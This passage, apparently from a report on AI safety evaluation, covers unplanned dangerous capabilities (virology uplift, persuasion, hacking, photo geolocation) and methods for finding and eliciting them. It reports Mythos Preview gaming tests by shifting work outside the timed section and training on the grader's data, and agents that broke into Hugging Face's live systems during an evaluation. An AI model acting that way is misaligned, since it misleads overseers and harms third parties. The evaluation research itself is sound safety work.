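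The largest public laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found much less. It gave 153 novices 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks, with safety training but no instructions for the experiments. They had to learn techniques that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. All had internet access, and half also had the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters turned off.

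Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seemed to help with some of the steps. 68.8% of people with models succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked stages. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. Too few people in either group completed the core tasks for the trial to detect a moderate benefit in that main outcome.

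One explanation for the gap is *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how people gain from hands-on work. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, show that bad advice from the models also played a part. They examined a step in which participants had to choose DNA fragments to join, a puzzle that needs no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right fragments, of whom 12 succeeded. However, many had ordered several fragments, and their notebooks show that they used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right fragments and a suitable method. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29), about twice what the original count implied.

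Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. The trial's result therefore applies to the models of mid-2025 and is a poor guide to later ones. A new trial might still not find a large benefit, since people who get past one obstacle may fail at the next. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that inexperience therefore gives less protection than many people assume.

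Earlier trials were mostly smaller and also gave mixed results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an OpenAI study of 50 experts and 50 students that found at most a mild benefit, an Anthropic laboratory study of eight participants that found none, and a later planning trial in which Claude Opus 4 improved results by a factor of 2.53. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing such figures directly, because the studies range from written tests to laboratory work. Trials with novices also don't measure how much AI helps well-resourced groups such as states. The same paper says these groups may gain less in relative terms, but that even a modest improvement in their abilities could matter more.

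### Persuasion

Persuasion is the one case in which researchers have separated the effects of general training and training for the dangerous skill itself. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a model and rated it again. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the final ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

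When told only to be as persuasive as possible, the models moved opinion by 8.34 points on average. The best of the other prompts, which asked for facts and evidence, raised this to 10.60 points, or 27% more. Anyone could therefore get about four-fifths of that larger effect by simply asking the model to be persuasive.

Larger models were more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in training compute adding about 1.6 points. The increase was about 1.8 points among a group of open models that the researchers had given identical training for ordinary conversation. These models differed in size and pretraining, and nobody had trained any of them to persuade, so the result is some of the cleanest evidence for a side effect in any of the cases.

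Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to improve persuasion directly. Fine-tuning models on successful conversations made no significant difference. A more effective method was to have the model write at least 12 versions of each reply, while a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, predicted which version would change the person's mind most. This added 2.3 points for open models. It raised the effect of the small Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat a much larger version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The average gain for commercial models was only 0.6 points. This method is closer to elicitation than to training a new skill, because the model could already write the winning reply.

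The researchers conclude that further gains are more likely to come from prompting and from *post-training*, the training that follows pretraining, than from larger models. Post-training includes ordinary chat training as well as training for persuasion, so gains from it are not necessarily deliberate. For example, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. The researchers estimate that a hundredfold increase in compute would add only 3.2 points. OpenAI has not published what it changed. It may have aimed for persuasiveness, or the model may have become more convincing as a side effect of being trained to give answers that people like.

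A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared general chat models with skilled people. The models had no training for persuasion beyond whatever their developers had given them, only the prompt that had worked best in the earlier study. Their opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the models moved it by 4.6 points more. A coaching tool that let the debaters practise against the AI narrowed the gap but did not close it.

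In a separate experiment with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

The advantage seems to come largely from speed and volume. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it matched the coached debaters. That is still impressive for a model that nobody is known to have trained for debate. Producing a lot of relevant information quickly also makes a chatbot useful for ordinary questions, which is a good reason to think that persuasion is a side effect. But this usefulness has limits, because in the 2025 study the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

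Overall, the two studies support the view that persuasive skill is a side effect that prompting and selection can strengthen, more than the view that it depends on special training. The main uncertainty is again what developers did. The open models show that persuasion can grow without anyone aiming at it, but not how much of the commercial models' skill arose that way.

### Photo location, and how the cases compare

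A simpler case is the ability to work out where someone took a photograph. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 with improved reasoning about images, users found that, given only a photo and a question, it could often identify the place from clues such as vegetation, road markings and the style of buildings. This is useful for checking news pictures and for stalking. OpenAI had already considered location-finding as a risk of its image-reading version of GPT-4 in 2023, so the skill was not a complete surprise. It probably came with general image reasoning, since it combines reading details in a picture with knowledge of the world. But as with hacking, OpenAI's published descriptions do not rule out that it included such tasks in training.

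The table grades how well the evidence supports calling each ability a side capability. The grades do not measure how dangerous the abilities are. Hacking has two rows because Anthropic's account of the training is clearer for Opus 5 than for Mythos Preview.

| Ability | Was it unplanned? | Was it present before anyone adapted the model? | Evidence for a side capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
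| Hacking in Claude Opus 5 | Yes, if Anthropic's account of the training is accurate | Yes, with tools | Fairly strong |
| Persuasion by general chat models | Probably; it grew with scale in open models that had only ordinary chat training | Yes, with a one-line prompt | Fairly strong for the basic skill, moderate for the best commercial models |
| Practical virology knowledge | Partly; developers want skill in biology, but a coding model also reached expert level | Yes | Moderate for knowledge, weak for help in a laboratory |
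| Hacking in Claude Mythos Preview | Disputed, especially for writing exploits | Yes, with tools | Moderate |
| Locating photographs | Probably, but the training tasks are unknown | Yes | Weak to moderate |
| Designing toxic molecules | Partly; the company planned the toxicity predictions but not their reverse use | Only the knowledge; people changed the objective and added data | Weak, though strong as evidence of dual use |

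## Choosing what to look for when nobody trained for it

Testers usually find an ability because somebody has already thought to look for it. SecureBio and Anthropic had virology and hacking tests ready because both dangers were well known. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals thought about poisons only after a conference asked it to speak about misuse.

A general model can attempt almost any task, so testers have to choose what to test. They can work from a list of known threats, break a dangerous task into smaller skills, predict a model's dangerous abilities from its general ability, or search without deciding in advance what to look for.

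### Lists of known threats

Most large developers start with a list of abilities to test for. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how some publish these lists in safety frameworks, which also explain how the test results will affect development and release. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) includes frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

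The lists are short. METR's template for such frameworks covers four risks: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer control an AI system. Anthropic also gave outside groups access to Mythos Preview to test it in these four areas.

A short list lets testers study each danger thoroughly. The Frontier Model Forum describes threat simulations, in which novices attempt the main steps of an attack with and without a model. The laboratory trial with 153 novices was similar and took eight weeks, so nobody could run one for each of hundreds of abilities. Most of the evidence on hacking and virology comes from tests for listed threats.

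Developers who test only for the dangers on a list can miss others. For example, the ability to work out where a photograph was taken could help a stalker, but it fits none of METR's four headings. Even a well-known danger can be missing from a list. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic assesses four risks under its formal safety policy: known types of chemical and biological weapons, new types of these weapons, misaligned models, and the automation of research. Hacking is not one of them, although it was the reason the company withheld the model. Anthropic tested for hacking anyway, but a developer that tested only for the risks in such a policy might not have.

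### Breaking a dangerous task into skills

A tester can also list the steps of a harmful task and ask which of them the target training rewards. The model will probably improve at those steps without anyone intending it. It is most likely to get stuck on the remaining steps, so those are worth testing separately.

This would have worked well for the drug-design software, which already had both of the skills needed to design a poison. An analyst could have seen the danger before anyone ran the experiment.

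For hacking, *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) provides a ready-made breakdown, dividing each of 430 tasks based on vulnerable software into three phases. In the analysis phase, the model gets the code without a description of the flaw and has to find and explain one. In the proof-of-concept phase, it gets the description and has to demonstrate the flaw, for instance by crashing the program. In the exploit phase, it has to do something an attacker would want, such as running its own code or retrieving private information. Every phase starts afresh, so a model that fails or refuses one can still attempt the others. Evaluators can therefore see which phases a model fails, which a single test of the whole attack would not show.

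Ordinary repair work trains the first two phases more directly than the third. To find out how much work remains after a proof of concept, Saebo and colleagues had three security experts grade each one on a four-level scale. At level 1 it only triggers the flaw, at level 3 it gives the attacker strong, reusable control, and at level 4 it achieves or nearly achieves the attacker's goal. Two models then tried to write exploits with and without a working proof of concept to start from.

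At level 3, this help raised successes from 14 to 17 out of 24 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and from 11 to 18 for MiMo V2.6 Pro. At level 4, both models reached 26 out of 27, up from 15 and 21 respectively. The level 4 result is unsurprising, because such a proof of concept is already almost an exploit. But the jump that Saebo and colleagues report between levels 2 and 3 is useful to testers, because it suggests checking specifically for the stronger forms of control, not just for crashes.

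Defensive and offensive skill also seem to go together in the benchmark's results. The three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, succeeded on 62–68% of safe requests and 59–64% of risky ones. However, the tasks in the different phases are not equally hard, and the exploit targets may be easier. Of the 86 exploit phases that have automatic checks, 60 come from Vulhub, a collection of vulnerable web applications and services, compared with 27 of the 190 analysis phases. The benchmark also measures finished models, so it cannot show which training produced a skill.

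Breaking tasks down takes a lot of expert time, and experts disagree about the results. Two of the graders gave a proof of concept the same level only 52.5% of the time, although they agreed 82.4% of the time on whether it was above or below level 2.5, the line between safe and risky. It is also hard to know when to stop dividing tasks. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* notes that finding and exploiting flaws in a web application seen only from outside is very different from doing so on a workstation with known software. A model could be good at one and poor at the other.

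This method can also mislead testers when a model improves at an unexpected part of the task. Mythos Preview, for example, improved most clearly at exploitation, the phase that coding practice trains least directly. Testers also still have to think of the dangerous task before they can break it down.

### Predicting from general ability

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. A tester can therefore estimate a model's overall ability and look at what other models of similar ability can do.

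Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, show how to reduce many benchmark scores to one number. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had taken only some of the tests, so a simple average would have favoured those that took the easy ones. Instead, they gave each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, related by this formula:

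predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. It rises towards 100% for more capable models and falls towards 0% for less capable ones, at a rate set by the slope. A computer takes a few seconds to adjust all the values so that the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Because the tests overlap, the method can compare two models that have no test in common.

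The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this approach on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Anthropic's index works the same way, using about 300 models and mostly internal benchmarks.

A model's *residual* is the difference between its actual and predicted scores. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the companies were training for different things.

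An invented example shows how a residual could reveal a side capability. Suppose a model has a general capability of 2.5 on the scale that Ho and colleagues use, and a test of writing exploits has a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 2. The predicted score is 1 / (1 + e^1), or about 27%. The model actually scores 73%, so the residual is 46 percentage points. By the same formula, a score of 73% corresponds to a capability of about 3.5. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models have improved by 0.55 units a year, so the model's exploit writing is ahead of its general capability by nearly two years of progress.

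The tester would then have to check whether a 46-point difference is unusual. It is worth investigating if other models' scores on this test typically differ from the prediction by 10 points, but it may mean little if they often differ by 40. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* reduces the risk of relying on one odd result by requiring at least two benchmarks in a domain. It holds the benchmarks' difficulties fixed and recalculates the model's capability from its results in that domain alone. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well at mathematics as one would expect from a model whose general score is 160.

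Testers cannot tell from a large residual alone what caused it. The developer may have trained the model on similar tasks, the answers may have leaked into its training data, or the testers may have given it better tools than earlier models had. A side capability that grows at the same rate as general ability produces no residual, so the general score serves as the warning.

Some dangerous knowledge does grow with general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used ordinary benchmarks to calculate a general capability score for each of 26 chat models. They compared these scores with the models' results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was about 0.88 for biology,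 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for hacking. (They report these as negative numbers because they give models with more hazardous knowledge a lower safety score.) For comparison, they cite a correlation of about 0.82 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university admission tests.

These correlations are high partly because the models differed so much, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B. Almost any test of knowledge would rank those two correctly. General ability may be a much poorer guide to differences among the strongest models. The questions also test only knowledge.

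Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two explanations for why scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability affects performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so training that improves this ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models improve at all of them because developers work on all of them. Side capabilities should be common in the deep world, while in the contingent world a general score would provide little evidence about an ability that nobody had worked on.

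Epoch AI found that a single dimension explained about half of the variation in benchmark scores, which fits either explanation. The next largest dimension was only borderline significant and mostly separated Claude models from others. Claude models were better at working as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers this slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had focused on coding agents and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. The results on hazardous knowledge are some evidence against it, since developers had little reason to teach models about weapons. But training on more text could increase both general and hazardous knowledge even if there were no single underlying ability.

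Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that was not in their training data, and checking whether more generally capable models do better. This would be close to a direct test for side effects, but outsiders don't know what the developers trained on.

Prediction takes little work once the benchmark scores exist, and it can begin before the model itself exists. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicts general ability from release dates and uses it to forecast results on benchmarks that include Cybench. Such predictions depend on the quality of the benchmarks, though, and Anthropic acknowledges that there are too few hard ones. Most of those in its index were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the model's general score is very uncertain. In the invented example, an uncertainty of 0.5 in the model's general capability would mean a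 predicted score anywhere from 12% to 50%. An actual score of 73% would still stand out, but 45% would fall within the predicted range.

Hacking is a particular problem because the general index contains almost no hacking benchmarks. Epoch AI had to add 34 to calculate the separate hacking score on which Mythos Preview stood out. An early version of the model has a hacking score but no general score, so nobody can use Epoch AI's figures to check whether its hacking was out of line with its other abilities. The method cannot produce a residual for a danger that has no benchmarks.

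### Models that invent tests for other models

Evaluators can run an open-ended search without first naming a danger to look for. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had a "scientist" model invent tasks for a "subject" model, which can be the same model.

The scientist model sees a sample of earlier tasks and writes a new kind of task as a computer program, with instructions and a way of scoring the answers. It checks its work and adjusts the difficulty to suit the subject model. It then compares the task with the most similar earlier ones and discards it if it is not "interestingly new". The subject attempts each remaining task several times, and another AI model judges the answers when there is no single correct one. Consistent success counts as a discovered capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

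Lu and colleagues first used GPT-4o in both roles. In 5,000 rounds it produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 broad groups, including puzzles, programming and legal interpretation, for about $0.10 each. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers could not find online, but failed to carry out a sequence of three arithmetic operations. The discoveries they highlight are harmless, so the study shows that the method can find surprising abilities, but not that it can find dangerous ones.

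Human reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and they mostly agreed with the AI judge's scoring. However, its scores were slightly too high, and they matched human judgments less often on very difficult tasks. That is a serious limitation for detecting unexpected dangerous skills, which may well involve such tasks.

The search was also far from complete, since about 20% of new proposals still passed the novelty check after 5,000 rounds. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, it found 2,873 new tasks for the same subject. Many were more unusual, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. The results therefore depend heavily on which model proposes the tasks, and a scientist trained to avoid harmful topics might not propose the ones that safety testers most need.

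All of these tasks involved a single exchange of text. The method could reveal that a model knows a lot about network security, but not that it can carry out a network break-in that takes hours.

Later work addresses some of these problems. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) has a model divide a subject area into a hierarchy of abilities, then chooses which ones to test so that fewer tests give a good overall picture. The method still relies on one scientist model, and the paper suggests using a panel instead. The system in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) generates harder variations of earlier tasks and completely new ones.

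Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, recommend a different kind of search, in which testers give models a few long, messy real-world tasks and study closely what happens. In their trial, an agent completed its task with only one avoidable human intervention, and they argue that such trials can give early warning of abilities that may soon be widespread. These trials cover the long tasks that the automated searches leave out, but each task takes much more work, so testers can try only a few.

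Giving capable agents so much freedom can be dangerous in itself. Saebo and colleagues report that during a hacking evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lu and colleagues ran their generated programs in isolated containers without internet access, which is safer but limits what a search can discover.

### Comparing versions and watching people use them

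Testers can narrow the search by looking for differences between a new model and its predecessor. Lu and colleagues showed one way to do this when they gave the 1,330 tasks invented for GPT-4o to a smaller model, Llama 3 8B. Llama did much worse than GPT-4o at multi-step reasoning but was closer to it in creative writing. A developer could run the same comparison on two versions of its own model to see where the new one had improved. But if the old tasks are too easy, both versions will solve them, so the developer would also need a new search designed around the new model.

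Evaluators who compare only scores can miss a new way of getting them. Anthropic checks the transcripts of its automated AI research tests for cheating and technical faults. It found two tricks by Mythos Preview that it had not seen from earlier models in those tests, and both would have looked like excellent results without the transcripts. In one test, where the model had to make a program run faster, it moved the work into a part of the program that the test did not time. In another, it found the data that the grader would use and trained its forecasting system on them.

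Employees who use a new model for their daily work can notice things that no test covers. This takes little extra effort, but their first impressions can be wrong. Anthropic followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. The contributions were real, but smaller or of a different kind than people had thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a human's idea. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and Anthropic suspects that further discussion would have changed some of the more optimistic answers.

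Internal use also tends to reveal only the abilities employees need. Software engineers will quickly notice when a model gets better at debugging, but they have little reason to ask it about growing viruses. Users outside the company have much more varied interests. This may be one reason that, as *The Singapore Consensus* notes, people often discover unexpected abilities only after a system's release.

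### The EU's requirement to look for the unexpected

In Europe, official guidance now includes open-ended testing. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models against "a range of foreseeable harms". The requirements also extend to harms that a company has not foreseen. METR's (2025) template for following the Code includes open-ended testing to discover unexpected behaviours and properties, as one part of evaluating a model alongside strong elicitation and safety margins.

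The results can affect a release, because companies that sign the Code agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its *systemic risks* (roughly, those that could cause large-scale harm) acceptable. But a general instruction to test openly can be read in many ways. A company could spend an afternoon trying unusual prompts, or it could run thousands of automated tasks and have specialists investigate the surprising results. Only the second approach would be likely to find an ability that takes tools or sustained effort to bring out.

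The Code is also voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, the law behind the Code. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, with enforcement due to begin a year later.

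## Testing with prompts, tools and large budgets

Once testers have chosen an ability to look for, they usually try to bring it out of the finished model before retraining it. They remove refusals, improve the instructions, supply tools, raise the token budget, repeat the attempt and read the transcripts. Each step addresses a reason the model might fail even if it has the ability.

### Removing refusals

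A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, so the first step is to test a helpful-only model. Testers without access to one can at least count refusals separately from wrong answers, as SecureBio did when Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of one of its tests. Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview and on several snapshots, which are copies of the model from different points in its training. To avoid refusals and estimate the most that the model could do, it reported the highest score from any version.

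Reporting the highest of several scores tends to overstate a model's capability slightly, because every score depends partly on luck. This is acceptable when estimating the upper limit of a model's capability, but it makes comparisons unfair if one model had more tries than another.

The helpful-only version may also differ from the final model. Because trials with human participants take a long time, Anthropic ran them on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot. Automated test scores made Anthropic confident that this snapshot was about as capable as the final model in the ways that mattered. But AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview could finish a simulated attack that an earlier one had failed, so comparing snapshots on long tasks too would be worthwhile.

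### Improving the instructions

A model may also fail because it misunderstands the task, answers in the wrong form or stops too early. Anthropic's testers read the failed biology runs, wrote prompts to fix the problems, and tried again. Better wording alone can make a clear difference, as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion study.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) asked a model after each answer to refine it or take a substantially different approach, without telling it whether the answer was right. This raised the share of problems solved by 9.3 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, and by 12.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software engineering problems.

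These gains are somewhat overstated, because a model got credit if any of its answers was correct, even if it later switched to a different one. This matters less on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that reached a correct answer tended to keep it. Testers also have to avoid prompts that reveal the answer.

### Supplying tools and a scaffold

A model that can describe an exploit but can't run code has no way to find out whether its first attempt works. Tools let it run the code and check, and a good scaffold also helps it keep track of a long task.

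Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, measured how much scaffolds improve performance without changing the models. They started with a basic scaffold that does little more than let the model type commands, then added file-editing tools, a to-do list, stored instructions for common jobs, summaries of earlier work, and helper agents that take on part of the task. On ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks that each involve writing a whole program from scratch, the full scaffold raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.88 to 50.25 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.14 to 51.35.

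Adding more parts does not always help. Used on their own, helpers with specific jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, raised Qwen's score by 5.91 points and DeepSeek's by 4.46, but general-purpose helpers lowered both scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a case in which cutting a model's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

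The benefit also depends on the model. On SWE-Bench Pro, a more elaborate scaffold called OpenCode added 6 points for the weakest Qwen model but only 2.67 for the strongest. But on longer, more open-ended tasks, only the stronger models made good use of OpenCode. Testers therefore can't rely on a scaffold they chose because it worked well with last year's model, since the new model may be the first one able to use something better.

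The effects are larger in work closer to the dangerous abilities. *SpatialBench* (2025) tests how well models analyze biological data. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% on it with a basic scaffold, 48.1% with Claude Code (Anthropic's coding scaffold) and 61.7% with the Latch agent.

A change of scaffold can move a model across a safety threshold. In one of Anthropic's tests of automated AI research, the model has to make a program run faster. The threshold is a 200-fold speedup, which Anthropic treats as equivalent to eight hours of human work. Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. The older Opus 4.5 had reached 252-fold with the standard scaffold, so results from that scaffold alone would have made the newer model look less capable.

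There is also evidence that scaffolds have very little effect on whether models succeed. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks, and the scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in success. It had a much larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, so an inefficient scaffold could still cause failures when the token budget is tight.

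*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) helps reconcile these findings. It measures how closely model rankings agree across scaffolds, and finds that agreement ranges from close on one benchmark to very slight on another. It therefore recommends testing models in several scaffolds. This is especially useful for a side capability, because testers may not know whether rankings on their task depend on the scaffold.

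### Raising the token budget

When a model reaches its limit on tokens (words or parts of words), the tester learns only that it had not finished by then. AISI's standard hacking tests stop at 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps this cap so that it can compare new models with old ones, but says the cap understates what the best models can do. Without it, those models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate their time horizons.

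AISI lets models use up to 100 million tokens in its simulated network attacks. It found that performance would probably keep improving with a larger budget, especially for recent models.

The token cap makes a large difference to measured capability. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to about 14. The higher figure is rough because it exceeds the length of the longest task in the set, which takes an expert 12 hours. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when they had at least 10 million tokens. The larger budget also made the apparent trend in progress over the past year about 60% steeper.

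Low token caps affect long tasks most. AISI compared the time people need for a task with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve it. When the human time doubles, the tokens needed rise by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 2. No model finished "The Last Ones", the simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Under AISI's standard cap, every model would have seemed unable to complete the attack.

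McFadyen and colleagues, mostly at AISI, ran six models with budgets well above the usual. The table shows the average gains, which varied widely between models on the first two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
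| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. But on HealthBench, models barely improved even with more than 600 times as many tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. If so, a test with a small budget is more likely to miss hacking skill than medical knowledge. However, models answered the questions in Humanity's Last Exam without tools too, and the larger budget helped a lot there. Testers therefore can't safely guess whether a larger budget will help on a new test.

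A large developer can afford to test with large token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60. At that average, ten attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks would cost about $7,100. Further gains quickly become more expensive, because each doubling of the token budget adds only about the same amount to the success rate.

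A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in long runs the scaffold has to replace older parts of the record with summaries. When Hu and colleagues added summaries to the basic scaffold, scores on ProgramBench fell by 4.86 points for Qwen and 3.85 for DeepSeek, probably because the models lost details they needed later. A failure after 40 million tokens may therefore result from the summaries.

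### Repeating the attempt

Even with a good setup, a model may succeed only occasionally. The 3/*n* rule for the upper limit on its success rate is an approximation that works less well when *n* is small. The exact 95% limit is the success rate *p* at which *n* failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A model that fails all ten attempts might still have a true success rate as high as 26%.

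In Anthropic's early Firefox work, Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. If there were 300 attempts, all with the same chance of success, the estimated success rate is 0.67%. At that rate, a test with ten attempts would show no successes 93.5% of the time, but someone who made 1,000 attempts could expect about seven, and an attacker who can check the results automatically needs only one. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on two successes. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 2.4%, or 1 to 24 expected successes in 1,000 attempts.

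Testers learn little about other tasks by repeating one task many times. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, and differences between models only 2.7%. In an extreme, invented case, a model always solves 10% of the tasks in some field and never solves the rest. A tester who picks one task at random and tries it 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing only failures. The formula would give an upper limit of about 3%, which is correct for that task but far too low for the field. A tester who tried 30 random tasks once each would see only failures about 4% of the time.

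Testers therefore need many tasks as well as many attempts at each. They also have to decide whether to spend tokens on one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two with the same total budget. Ten short attempts solved 60.6% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and one long attempt solved 41.7%. On FrontierMath, the gap was smaller, with scores of 65.3% and 62.5%, and three of the newest models did better with one long attempt.

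Feedback can also increase how much a model gains from repeated attempts. When McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each answer was correct, the gain from further answers on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 9.3 points to 25.2. A realistic test should provide this feedback if an attacker would have it. An attacker can see at once whether a server exploit worked, but may not find out for weeks that a virology protocol was faulty.

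### Forecasting what rare prompts will bring out

People who misuse a model can also change their wording, and one request may succeed where thousands fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such rare successes from a small test. They used a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then measured how likely four models were to give a particular harmful answer to each request.

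A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the researchers could calculate the probability of the whole answer directly. This let them measure probabilities far too small to detect by ordinary sampling.

Most of the risk comes from the few most effective requests. Jones and colleagues use the ten most effective requests in a small test to estimate how effective the best request would be in a much larger set. They assume that the negative logarithm of the success probability falls as a power of the number of requests. For example, suppose the best of 100 requests succeeds with probability 10^−8, and the best of 1,000 with probability 10^−4. Ten times as many requests have halved the negative logarithm from 8 to 4. If each further tenfold increase halves it again, the best of 10,000 requests will succeed one time in 100, and the best of 100,000 one time in 10. Someone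 who tried each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen no successes.

Misuse forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the risk from 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That makes them useful as a warning, but not precise. Across the different test sizes, forecasts of the best request's success rate were too low 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high.

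The method also assumes that future requests will resemble the ones in the test. An attacker who learns from each refusal breaks this assumption. The method works best for short answers that a model knows but usually withholds. It would be much harder to apply to a long hacking task, which can succeed in too many ways for anyone to calculate the probability of success directly.

### Reading the transcripts

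The record of a model's attempt often shows why it failed, which a score does not. McFadyen and colleagues recorded how each run ended. In the runs where models found out whether their answers were correct, 39% of the failures on TerminalBench reached the token limit, compared with about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. Almost all the other failures ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer. A larger token budget might well turn some of the TerminalBench failures into successes, but the models that repeated themselves probably need a new approach.

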